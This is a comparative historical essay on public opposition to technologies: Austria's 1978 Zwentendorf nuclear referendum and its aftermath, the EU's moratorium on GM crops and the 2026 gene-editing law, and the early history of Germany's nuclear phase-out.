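Party loyalty mattered a great deal in the referendum. The best evidence on how people voted is a 1979 survey study reproduced in *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (Martinovsky, 2012). Among Socialist supporters, 52 percent said they had voted yes and 13 percent no, compared with 9 percent yes and 53 percent no among People's Party supporters. Among those who reported a yes or no vote, 80 percent of Socialist supporters followed their party's line and voted yes, while about 85 percent of People's Party supporters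 voted no.

The study nevertheless concluded that the result would have been about the same without the parties' influence, because party loyalty took roughly as many votes from one side as from the other. Some conservatives who liked nuclear power voted no out of loyalty, while many Socialists who disliked it stayed at home to avoid voting against Kreisky. Karl Blecha, who headed the society that published the study, was a senior Socialist who had supported the plant. The conclusion suited him as a defender of Kreisky but not as a supporter of Zwentendorf, so it is hard to say which way he would have been biased.

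A poll of 1,500 people in the summer of 1980 found something similar, according to *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, a PLAGE article by the anti-nuclear activist Heinz Stockinger. Overall, 52.5 percent were still against the plant, but 51.4 percent of those certain to vote in a second referendum were in favour. Among those who might stay at home, 64 percent were against. The polling institute thought that most of these reluctant opponents were Socialists who did not want to defy their party. Stockinger takes this as proof that Kreisky's hint had helped the plant. The poll is good evidence that some Socialist opponents stayed away, but little evidence of how many conservatives voted no in 1978 to get rid of Kreisky.

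Conservatives who favoured the plant also stayed away from the polls. The People's Party had told its supporters to follow their conscience, and turnout was low in many places where the party dominated. Bayer thinks the party's failure to call for a yes vote probably decided the result.

None of these studies can show whether Kreisky's hint helped or hurt the plant overall. The margin was less than one percentage point, and the surveys' errors were much larger. In the 1979 study, only 24 percent of people said they had not voted, when the true figure was 36 percent. Kreisky believed the defeat would have been catastrophic without his intervention. He may have been right, but he had an obvious interest in believing it.

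The effect of the People's Party's change of side is much easier to judge. In a poll before parliament returned to the question in 1985, 40 percent of the party's supporters wanted to open the plant, compared with the 9 percent who said they had voted for it in 1978. Public opinion had become more favorable to nuclear power by then, so party loyalty can't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that quite a few conservatives had no firm objection to the reactor, and the yes side would almost certainly have won if both large parties had backed the plant.

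But the vote was about nuclear power as well. In Vorarlberg the Socialists had won 35.6 percent at the 1975 election, yet only 15.6 percent voted for the plant, so many Socialist voters there must have voted no or stayed at home. The vote in Vienna looked more like an ordinary election, with 68 percent voting yes in the working-class district of Simmering and 72 percent voting no in the wealthy city centre.

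Kreisky offered his resignation after the vote, but his party refused it and gave him wider powers. In the May 1979 election the Socialists won 51.02 percent of the vote, their best result ever (Campbell 1998, *Der politische Paradigmenbruch in Österreich*). The referendum had therefore let opponents of the plant reject it without rejecting the government. In an ordinary election, a Socialist who disliked Zwentendorf would have had to choose between opposing the plant and supporting the party.

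### The law that turned a vote into a ban

On the night of the referendum, Kreisky told his colleague Heinz Fischer that a very narrow no was better than a very narrow yes, because the party would have struggled with a yes until the election. He now wanted to be done with the subject.

The referendum stopped one law from taking effect but did not ban nuclear power. Two writers had pointed out beforehand, in a guide to the debate, that a no vote would not automatically make it illegal to start the plant. A Reuters report in The Press, *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978), called the referendum non-binding. The result was binding for the law on the ballot, but Kreisky and his colleagues feared that the plant's owners could still go to court to demand an operating licence.

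The government wrote a two-sentence law, which parliament passed unanimously on 15 December 1978. It banned building plants that generate electricity by nuclear fission and operating any that already existed. Neither large party expected to gain from nuclear power in the coming election campaign, so both were happy to drop it.

The nuclear ban was an ordinary law that parliament could have repealed with a simple majority, which the Socialists held until 1983. They did not repeal it because both large parties had said that only a second referendum could overturn the first. The Socialists added that they would call one only if two thirds of parliament agreed, which gave the People's Party a veto. The Socialists could have broken this political promise, but doing so would have meant openly overruling the voters.

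### The attempts to reopen the question

After oil prices rose sharply again in 1979, leaving a finished power plant idle seemed wasteful. In 1980 a petition to repeal the ban, strongly supported by the unions, collected about 421,000 signatures, more than the 200,000 needed to require parliament to consider it. A rival petition against the plant collected only 147,000. A subcommittee met thirteen times to discuss the repeal but reached no conclusion, and the petition lapsed in 1983.

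The owners meanwhile mothballed the plant so they could still start it if the law changed. They looked into converting it to oil, coal or gas, but found conversion too expensive or the fuel too hard to secure. They also sued the state for 7.2 billion schillings in compensation and eventually lost.

Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, made the most serious attempt to open the plant. In 1984 the head of the state electricity company travelled to Beijing to discuss a Chinese offer to take the nuclear waste, and a safety commission found that the plant still met international standards. Polls had turned in favour of nuclear power. On 21 March 1985 parliament voted 91 to 90 in favour of holding a second referendum, about 30 votes short of the two thirds needed.

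The People's Party had voted against the proposal as a bloc, although some of its politicians wanted the plant. Bayer suspects that its leaders did not want to hand the Socialists a victory, whereas both parties would look equally bad if the plant stayed closed. He found no sign that the anti-nuclear movement, which had largely disappeared after the referendum, influenced the vote. But the movement's earlier success still mattered in 1985, because without the first referendum, a second one would not have required a two-thirds majority.

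That spring the owners agreed to quietly wind up the company and began selling the fuel rods and other parts. Sinowatz and some members of the People's Party kept looking for a way to open the plant. By then Zwentendorf had never run and had cost 14 billion schillings (just over €1 billion), including years of maintenance.

### Chernobyl and the making of a consensus

The Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986 ended the argument over Zwentendorf. Within days of learning how serious the accident was, both main candidates for the Austrian presidency, the mayor of Vienna and Sinowatz himself came out against the plant. Anton Benya, the head of the unions and one of the plant's most persistent supporters, said he would now rely only on hydropower. According to *Ich bin der Meinung* (Hirschmann, 2012), a study of Kreisky's communication before the referendum, support for opening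 the plant fell from 60 to 10 percent. The accident also turned many Germans against nuclear power, but unlike Germany, Austria had no running reactors to close.

Bayer sees Austria's consensus against nuclear power as mostly the work of parties and interest groups rather than of the protest movement or the public. Austrians often describe it as the direct result of the protests and the referendum, but Bayer's main argument is that this account is largely a myth. Between 1978 and 1986 public opinion moved towards nuclear power, and so did many politicians. In 1985 a Socialist deputy even cited the hundreds of reactors running safely around the world as a reason to open Zwentendorf. After Chernobyl the same parties presented the referendum as proof that Austria had been wiser than its neighbours. This was a welcome source of national pride when the wartime record of Kurt Waldheim, who became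 president in 1986, was damaging the country's reputation.

Müller also emphasises the parties' role in *Austria*, a chapter on the country's nuclear policy since the 1950s. Its subtitle describes the change as "From Party Competition Accident to State Doctrine". But Müller argues that the parties changed their positions several times in response to public opinion, because they wanted votes. This fits 1986 better than a purely top-down account. Chernobyl frightened voters and politicians at the same time, and a fall from 60 to 10 percent is too large and too fast to be mainly the work of politicians. Party leaders probably had more influence afterwards, when they made rejecting nuclear power part of how Austrians saw their country.

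Austria's consensus against nuclear power has been very stable. Opposition had stayed at 85 to 90 percent since 1986, according to Stockinger's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998). In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution, which made it much harder to repeal. Conservative governments have defended it as firmly as Socialist ones. According to The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021), Sebastian Kurz, a chancellor from the People's Party, said he would never allow nuclear power in Austria and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia to close their reactors. State kindergartens in Vienna routinely ask parents for permission to give their children iodine if there is a nuclear accident.

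The referendum alone probably would not have kept Austria out of nuclear power for good, but it kept the reactor off for the seven and a half years before Chernobyl. If Zwentendorf had been running in 1986, the government would have had to close a working plant that supplied a noticeable share of the country's electricity to give up nuclear power, which most European countries with reactors did not do after Chernobyl.

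### What replaced the electricity

Austria already generated most of its electricity from rivers, and it kept building hydropower plants. The electricity companies built a coal- and gas-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, and the station burned coal until 2019. In 1984 protesters also stopped a large hydroelectric dam at Hainburg, downstream from Vienna, by occupying the wetland where it was to be built. Many campaigners against the Zwentendorf plant and the Hainburg dam later helped found the Austrian Greens, who entered parliament in 1986.

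Austria still imported nuclear power after rejecting Zwentendorf. Hirschmann reports that these imports made up 6 percent of Austrian electricity consumption in 2010, roughly what the plant would have supplied. In a 2011 survey for two environmental groups, 80 percent of Austrians opposed such imports. In 2012 the government decided that suppliers would have to prove where all their electricity came from, starting in 2013 with electricity for households.

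These rules apply to certificates, which suppliers can buy separately from the electricity. An Austrian supplier can buy certificates from a Norwegian dam, for example, while some of the current in the Austrian grid comes from Czech reactors. So suppliers can sell all their electricity as nuclear-free, even though Austria still imports electricity from countries with nuclear plants.

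## Genetically modified crops in Europe

From October 1998 until 2004, the European Union (EU) had a de facto moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops. National officials stopped granting approvals, a few governments banned crops that the EU had already approved, and supermarkets stopped buying GM ingredients. The EU never held a decisive vote on GM crops like the one in which Austrians stopped the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. It has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed. European farmers can still plant only one, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain.

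### What the first crops did

Scientists usually make a GM plant by inserting a gene from another organism. Almost all the early commercial crops had one of two new traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Monsanto's soybeans, for example, tolerated the company's own weedkiller, Roundup. Insect-resistant plants carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that lets them make a protein that poisons certain insects. Caterpillars that bore into the stem of Bt maize die, so the farmer loses less of the crop.

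Both traits helped farmers and seed companies, but the oil or flour that shoppers bought looked, tasted and cost the same as before. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) reported on a survey of 16,082 people and called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. Europeans supported medicines made with GM bacteria, even when they thought them risky, because they could see what the medicines were for. The argument that GM crops would feed poor countries persuaded few people, since European shops were full of food, some of it from those countries.

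Shoppers did accept one GM food that saved them money. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled as GM and cost less than ordinary purée, and they sold well for more than two years before the chains dropped them in 1999.

### How the EU approved a crop

A 1990 law, Directive 90/220, required a risk assessment for every GM crop before anyone could sell it. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011) attributes this largely to Green parties and environmental groups, which found allies in the European Parliament, several national governments and the environment department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament had come within one vote of supporting a five-year ban on certain products of genetic engineering. The biotechnology industry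 opposed a special law but was too badly organised to prevent one. The opponents had helped create a procedure that they could later obstruct, years before most Europeans had heard of GM food.

Levidow (2001), in *Precautionary uncertainty*, a study of how European regulators handled GM crops, describes the main stages:

1. The company applied in one member state and submitted its own risk assessment.
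2. If that country's authority was in favour, it sent the application to all the other member states, which could ask for more information or object.
3. If they objected, a committee of national officials voted on the crop.
4. If the committee could not agree, the decision went to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote.
5. If the Council did not decide either, the Commission could approve the crop itself. The country that had received the application then signed the authorisation, which was valid throughout the EU.

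The committee and the Council needed a qualified majority to make a decision, meaning a large majority in which bigger countries have more votes. In the late 1990s this was 62 of the 87 votes, so countries with 26 votes between them could block a decision. France and Italy had ten votes each, so together they needed only one or two smaller countries to join them.

Under the rules, such a minority could only delay a crop, because the Commission made the final decision, but opponents had other ways to stop it. The country that had handled the application could refuse to sign the authorisation. Any member state could invoke a safeguard clause to restrict an approved crop on its own territory, and lifting the restriction required another round of votes. The Commission could also choose not to overrule the member states, which became its policy for several years.

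### Mad cow disease, soybeans and Dolly the sheep

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. For years it had told the public, on scientific advice, that the beef was safe. A month later the Commission approved Monsanto's soybeans, also on scientific advice. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it helped trigger the opposition because it discredited the kind of experts who were now vouching for GM food. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), which concentrates on France, adds that scandals over HIV-contaminated blood and asbestos had a similar effect there. Many people concluded that companies and officials sometimes disregarded health risks to protect economic or political interests.

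The first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe in late 1996. Traders had mixed them with ordinary beans, and soy goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not recognise the GM ingredients or easily avoid them. In December the Commission also decided to allow an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, although Austria, Britain, Sweden and Denmark objected.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within three days, according to Gaskell, the press was writing about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell thinks such coverage can have a lasting effect on how people picture a technology, even if they do not simply absorb what they read.

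Campaigners were ready to use these events. In France, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and organic farming associations led the opposition at first, and a small farmers' union and anti-globalisation groups joined later. They sent out press releases, petitions and standard letters to politicians, and were early users of mailing lists and websites. Bonny reports that the GM campaign also revived Greenpeace's French branch, which had been in serious financial trouble.

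### How far opinion moved

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular survey of EU countries. Using the 1996 and 1999 surveys, Gaskell counted people as opponents if they said GM food was useless, risky and morally unacceptable and should not be encouraged. Supporters gave the opposite answers, although some accepted that there were risks. Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share of opponents rose from 39 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999. It rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, where campaigners had organised supermarket boycotts.

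These figures exaggerate the change because they leave out about half of respondents, who skipped a question or gave some other combination of answers. Among everyone interviewed, the share of opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the share of supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent. Many former supporters probably became unsure rather than hostile.

Simpler questions produced more hostile answers. Bonny reports that in 2001, 71 percent of people in the EU agreed that they did not want GM food, and 95 percent wanted the right to choose. In 2005, 58 percent opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs, says new report* (2006). The questions were worded too differently for these results to show a trend between the two years.

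Europeans worried much more about eating GM food than about growing GM crops. On average, they were neutral about the crops in 1999, and Gaskell concludes that the environmental dangers some campaigners emphasised mattered less to the public than food safety and choice. Yet much of the official dispute was about the environment, because Directive 90/220 dealt mainly with the release of GM organisms into the environment. Governments that wanted to respond to worries about food therefore had to find environmental reasons to act, such as the behaviour of weeds and insects.

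### The supermarkets withdraw

In 1998, the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that its own-brand products would contain no GM ingredients. Bigger chains followed, and Gaskell thinks they wanted to protect their competitive position more than they worried about safety. No customers were asking for GM soy, so a chain earned almost nothing extra by using it and could lose customers to a rival that advertised GM-free food.

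A few chains sell most of Britain's groceries, so their decisions mattered far more than those of individual shoppers. Farmers and food manufacturers had little reason to use a crop the main buyers refused. The withdrawal also made the public more suspicious. People in Gaskell's discussion groups took it as confirmation that the shops had been selling them unsafe food for years without telling them.

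The boycott depended on shoppers knowing which foods contained GM ingredients. The EU began to require some labels in 1997, but the rules were vague and did not cover the soy and maize it had already approved. Skogstad, who interviewed people on both sides, found that groups such as Greenpeace came to see compulsory labels as almost as good as a ban. They could not get a permanent ban through the EU's institutions, but they expected shoppers to reject anything with a GM label. The industry accepted labels in the hope that approvals would resume.

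### National bans and France's change of side

Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned Novartis's maize almost as soon as the Commission had approved it. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming, nearly three times as many as had signed the 1980 petition to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. According to *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006), the EU's scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified that same month, but the Council refused to vote on removing them, and in September the Commission demanded that all three countries lift their bans. In June 2005 the Council upheld several national bans against the Commission's wishes (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Environment Council*, 2005).

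France's change of policy hurt the industry more, because France had sponsored several of the crops. One was an oilseed rape that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. France had recommended it to the other member states, and the Commission agreed to approve it. But protests were growing in France, and many scientists had signed a petition for a moratorium. In November 1997 the French government said it would delay signing the authorisation until studies had shown no risk to the environment and the country had held a public debate.

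The government could cite new evidence. Oilseed rape can cross with related weeds, and the company had argued that the offspring would be too weak and infertile to survive. Levidow describes experiments in France and Denmark in which researchers crossed the offspring with the weeds again. The first generation was indeed less fertile, but within a few generations fertility had recovered almost to the level of the weed. The gene for herbicide tolerance could therefore persist in wild plants.

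The dispute was mainly over whether it would matter if weeds became tolerant to a weedkiller. British regulators had accepted that this might happen, but called it an "agricultural problem", since farmers could use another weedkiller. Denmark wanted less weedkiller of any kind because it gets its drinking water from the ground. Austria wanted to promote organic farming, which does not use such chemicals. More experiments could show how often the plants crossed, but not what sort of farming a country should have. Levidow argues that conflicts like this made the scientific uncertainty important, rather than the other way round.

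### The declarations of June 1999

By 1998 the EU had approved 16 GM organisms, and another 11 were awaiting approval. In June 1999 the environment ministers met to revise Directive 90/220, and two groups of governments issued declarations. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden made a milder promise to take a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and authorise no GM organism until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration. Both texts, which appear in eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament, mention the need to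 restore public trust.

The five countries that promised a suspension had 30 votes in the Council, four more than they needed to block a decision. The table shows each government's position in June and opposition to GM food later that year among people who fitted one of Gaskell's patterns.

| Country | Opponents of GM food, 1999 (%) | Declaration in June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 81 | Suspend approvals |
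| Austria | 70 | Precautionary approach |
| Luxembourg | 70 | Suspend approvals |
| Denmark | 65 | Suspend approvals |
| France | 65 | Suspend approvals |
| Sweden | 59 | Precautionary approach |
| Belgium | 53 | Precautionary approach |
| United Kingdom | 53 | Neither |
| Germany | 51 | Precautionary approach |
| Italy | 51 | Suspend approvals |
| Portugal | 45 | Neither |
| Ireland | 44 | Neither |
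| Finland | 31 | Precautionary approach |
| Spain | 30 | Precautionary approach |
| Netherlands | 25 | Precautionary approach |

Opposition averaged 66 percent in the countries that promised a suspension, 46 percent in those that promised precaution and 47 percent in those that signed nothing. Governments with more hostile publics tended to take a harder line. But the interviews took place after the declarations, so the governments' positions may have made some people more hostile.

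### When the moratorium began and ended

Sources date the de facto moratorium differently because no institution ever adopted it. Levidow reports delays from the middle of 1998. The United States and Canada counted from October 1998, when the last approvals came. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel dated it from June 1999, the month of the declarations. The EU's lawyers told the panel that there had never been a moratorium.

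The moratorium's end date is just as vague. The WTO panel described a moratorium up to August 2003 only because the panel was set up that month and did not judge later events. The EU finished its new rules on labelling and tracing in 2003 and approved a GM product again in 2004.

The new rules did not end the disagreement. Tiberghien and Papic found that from 2003 the Council repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority for or against a new product. The Commission then approved the product itself, and had approved nine by May 2006. A blocking minority had been able to stop approvals in 1999, when the Commission was unwilling to act alone, but could no longer stop imports once the Commission was willing.

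The moratorium hardly ended for planting. In 2010 the Commission approved a potato that produces starch for industry, but the manufacturer, BASF, withdrew it after two years and a court later annulled the approval. European farmers can still plant only one GM crop, a Monsanto maize approved in 1998.

### Fewer trials, little planting and imported feed

Companies soon lost interest in developing GM crops for Europe. New field trials in the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. In 2003 the Commission warned that public opposition was driving biotechnology companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States in 2012.

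European farmers planted about 148,000 hectares of GM maize in 2013, the peak year, compared with about 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States. More than 90 percent of the European crop was in Spain, where the caterpillars that Bt maize kills are a serious pest.

But Europe's farm animals eat a lot of GM soy. European farmers grow far less protein feed than their animals need, so the EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM. The moratorium mainly changed where the imports came from. Tiberghien and Papic report that it redirected much of the EU's soy and maize trade from the United States to Brazil and Argentina. Argentina was already growing mostly GM soy, and Brazil legalised it within a few years.

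This displacement has lasted partly because shoppers cannot see it. Sellers must label GM feed, but not the meat, milk or eggs of animals that ate it. A supermarket can keep GM ingredients out of its own products and still sell pork from pigs raised on GM soy. Campaigners largely kept GM crops out of Europe's fields and out of foods that would need a GM label, but they did much less to reduce the amount that farmers elsewhere grew for Europe.

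### The case at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's moratorium. American industry groups estimated that it had cost exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. In September 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium and unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to the US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that the national bans broke WTO rules because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

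The panel objected to the delay, but it rejected most of the complainants' other arguments against the moratorium and did not find that the EU had to accept GM food. It did not examine whether GM products were safe, or whether they were essentially the same as ordinary ones, as the complainants had claimed. *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*, by the campaign group GMWatch, quotes the ruling on both points. The EU might have complied with the ruling if it had assessed each product promptly and then refused it on good evidence.

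The ruling had very little effect on what European farmers grew. The EU replied that its system was working again, and the parties repeatedly extended the EU's deadline to comply. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later both sides agreed to suspend the proceedings. Canada and Argentina later settled, but the American case is still formally pending.

### The right to opt out

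In 2010 the Commission tried to end the deadlock by proposing that each country decide for itself whether to allow planting. It hoped that governments would stop blocking crops across the EU if they could ban them at home. Ministers reached agreement in June 2014. The main change, according to the Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 12 June 2014* (2014), was that countries could restrict or ban GM crops for reasons other than health and the environment, such as social and economic effects. Governments no longer had to claim that a crop was dangerous when their real objection was that voters or farmers did not want it.

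The law took effect in 2015. By October of that year, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out for their whole territory, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. The Commission had hoped the law would lead to more approvals, but the EU has still not approved another GM crop for planting. The opt-out covers only planting. When the Commission proposed a similar right to refuse imported GM food and feed, the European Parliament voted it down, partly because farmers depended on the feed.

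### Food safety and farmland wildlife

Scientific bodies broadly agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe as ordinary ones. *Biotech food is safe*, an account by the industry's European association on analytica-world, reports that the Commission's research centre found no demonstrated health effect from any GM food. The US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after reviewing hundreds of studies. Times Higher Education's *Modified Foods Should be Judged Case-by-Case, Scientists Say* describes an earlier Academies report, which recommended judging each food separately because any breeding method can change a plant in unintended ways. So the public's main worry has little scientific support, at least for the crops regulators have assessed.

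The concern about wildlife was better founded. British conservation agencies feared that herbicide-tolerant crops would let farmers kill nearly all the weeds in a field, leaving less food for insects and birds. To test this, the government paid for farm-scale trials from 2000. Researchers sowed half of each field with a GM crop and half with an ordinary variety, using about 60 fields for each crop. The GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects, such as butterflies. The GM maize had more weeds than the ordinary maize, because farmers treated ordinary maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw.

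The differences came from the weedkillers and not from the inserted genes, so they are not evidence about Bt crops. They do show that weedkiller use, which British regulators had once set aside as an agricultural question, affected the environment. In March 2004 the government agreed to let farmers grow the GM maize under certain conditions. Within weeks Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

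### Why the opponents succeeded

Public opinion gave governments a reason to stop approvals, but it does not explain why the EU stopped them everywhere, since most people with a settled view in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland supported GM food. Tiberghien and Papic report that Japan's government also faced strong public pressure and adopted strict rules on safety and labelling. But the debate there had calmed down by the early 2000s, and Japan kept trading with the United States and Canada. Tiberghien and Papic attribute Europe's instability to the way the EU divides power among many governments and institutions, which gave small countries, regions and campaign groups repeated chances to intervene. This explains how a minority got its way better than it explains why so many governments wanted to join that minority.

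Food scandals explain the timing of the opposition well, but they explain the differences between countries poorly. Britain had by far the most cases of BSE, yet its opposition to GM food in 1999 only matched the EU average. Austria and Denmark were already among the most sceptical countries in 1996. The 1996 survey was conducted in the autumn, after the British announcement, so the shock of BSE cannot by itself explain the rise in opposition over the next three years. The shock more likely left people ready to believe the campaigns that followed. In 1999 only 30 percent of Europeans thought companies developing biotechnology products were doing a good job for society, while 38 percent disagreed.

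Green parties were useful elite allies, but their presence in government does not closely match how countries voted. France and Italy, which had Green environment ministers, promised a suspension, but so did Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg, which had no Green ministers. Germany signed the milder declaration, even though its environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, was a Green and chaired the June 1999 meeting. The Greens' earlier work on Directive 90/220 probably mattered more than their presence in government.

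Protectionism seems the weakest of these explanations, though the American government suspected Europe of protecting its farmers. Some small farmers did campaign against GM crops, and American maize growers did lose sales. But a government that wanted to protect its farmers would hardly stop them from using a technology while letting in GM feed from their competitors. The main beneficiaries were soy growers in Brazil and Argentina, and the losers included European companies such as Novartis, Bayer and BASF.

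The opposition made a very large difference. GM crops were already spreading quickly in other countries, and the EU was approving several a year before the protests grew, whereas the American airliner had doubtful prospects even with full funding. Not every GM crop would have suited Europe. Bt maize, for example, is of little use where its pests are rare. But without the opposition, European farmers would almost certainly have planted herbicide-tolerant rape, beet and maize on a large scale within a few years.

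### The 2026 law on gene editing

The EU is now partly relaxing its rules. Newer methods such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws also applied to plants edited this way. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for them, which entered into force on 16 July, according to the European Commission. The old GM rules will still cover gene-edited plants until the new law starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

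The law creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified that a plant meets this standard, it is exempt from the GM rules. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed rules for early 2028, so companies do not yet know exactly what they will have to prove.

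At the Parliament's request, the law excludes from category 1 any plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports. These two traits started the dispute in 1996. The law also doesn't cover farm animals or microorganisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists this omission and the treatment of organic farming among the law's remaining limitations.

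In the Council of the EU (2026), all five countries that had promised in 1999 to suspend approvals voted for the law, which shows how much the politics have changed. The vote was still close. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the law, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. These nine countries have about 34 percent of the EU's population, and a minority needs just over 35 percent to block a law, so Sweden or Portugal could have stopped it by joining them. Austria argued that dropping risk assessments for category 1 plants violated the precautionary principle and that consumers had a right to information and choice, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*.

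European opposition has therefore kept the original kinds of GM crop out of nearly all the continent's fields for more than 25 years, and the new law does not change that. But opposition has not stopped the EU from accepting a newer technology that serves some of the same purposes. Opponents will find it harder to organise another boycott, because food from category 1 plants will not need a GM label.

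## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors on 15 April 2023. In early 2011 it still had 17, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. German opponents had to shut down plants that were already running, unlike opponents of the American airliner, the Zwentendorf plant and GM crops. They also faced utilities that were making good profits from plants they had long since paid off.

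Germany adopted a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government weakened that law only a few months before the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and parliament passed the decisive phase-out law on 30 June 2011, less than four months after the accident. Many foreign observers saw the 2011 law as a panicked reaction, although its end date was nearly the same as the one set in 2002.

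### From Wyhl to the Greens

In the early 1970s both large West German parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU, with their Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), supported nuclear power. The first serious resistance came at Wyhl, a village near the French border where a utility planned a reactor. In February 1975 local wine growers occupied the building site with activists from the nearby university city of Freiburg and from France and Switzerland. Police removed them with excessive force while the country watched on television, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history of the Energiewende*. About 28,000 people then reoccupied the site. Opponents also sued. A court allowed construction in 1982, but a year later the state's conservative premier said the plant was not needed for the time being, and the utility never built it.

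The movement rarely repeated this success. In February 1981, about 100,000 people protested against the reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, where they faced 10,000 police officers, but the reactor started up five years later. Christoph Becker-Schaum, who directs the archives of the Greens' political foundation, describes the years after Wyhl as "mostly defeats". The movement could draw large crowds, but few of its members knew how to deal with ministries, courts and professional lobbyists.

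Their defeats led anti-nuclear activists to build more effective organisations. In 1977 some of them helped found the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, a research institute that could challenge the industry's engineers on technical questions. Klaus Traube, who had held senior posts in the nuclear industry, changed sides after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979 and advised both the movement and the SPD. In 1980 activists from several protest movements founded the Greens as a national party, which entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983. Most movements have to find allies among existing politicians, but the anti-nuclear movement also helped put its own activists into parliament.

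### Chernobyl and the Social Democrats

The Chernobyl explosion sent a radioactive cloud over parts of Germany in the spring of 1986. West German authorities took days to warn people not to drink fresh milk, and parents kept their children out of playgrounds because they feared the sand was contaminated. Becker-Schaum says the accident changed the minds of many people who had supported nuclear power or had no opinion, including conservatives and trade unionists, and that most Germans opposed it from then on.

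The accident also settled a long argument inside the SPD, which decided that summer to give up nuclear power within ten years. This mattered more than the size of the protests, because voters could now choose between two large parties that disagreed on nuclear power. But the SPD was in opposition, and the conservative government rejected a phase-out and created an environment ministry instead (Deutschlandmuseum, *The end of nuclear power*). The three reactors that the industry had begun after the de facto moratorium of 1977 to 1982 opened in 1988 and 1989. No utility built another, and these three were the last to close, in 2023.

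### The 2002 law and the 2010 extension

The SPD and the Greens won the 1998 election and formed a government under Gerhard Schröder. The government negotiated with the utilities because they would have demanded compensation if it had simply ordered the reactors to close. In 2000 the two sides agreed to limit each reactor's life to about 32 years by capping the electricity it could still produce. A reactor had to close when it reached its cap, so the closing dates depended on how much each plant ran, but the last reactor would have closed around 2022. The agreement became law in 2002, along with a ban on new plants, and two old reactors closed in 2003 and 2005.

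Many activists and Greens felt betrayed because they had wanted an immediate end to nuclear power. They also feared, correctly, that such a long transition would let the utilities reopen the deal once the conservatives returned to power. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), Merkel, who then led the CDU in opposition, called the agreement a "destruction of national property" and promised to revoke it. In 2006, as chancellor, she said she would always consider it absurd to close safe plants that emitted no carbon dioxide, but she could not revoke the agreement then because she was governing with the SPD.

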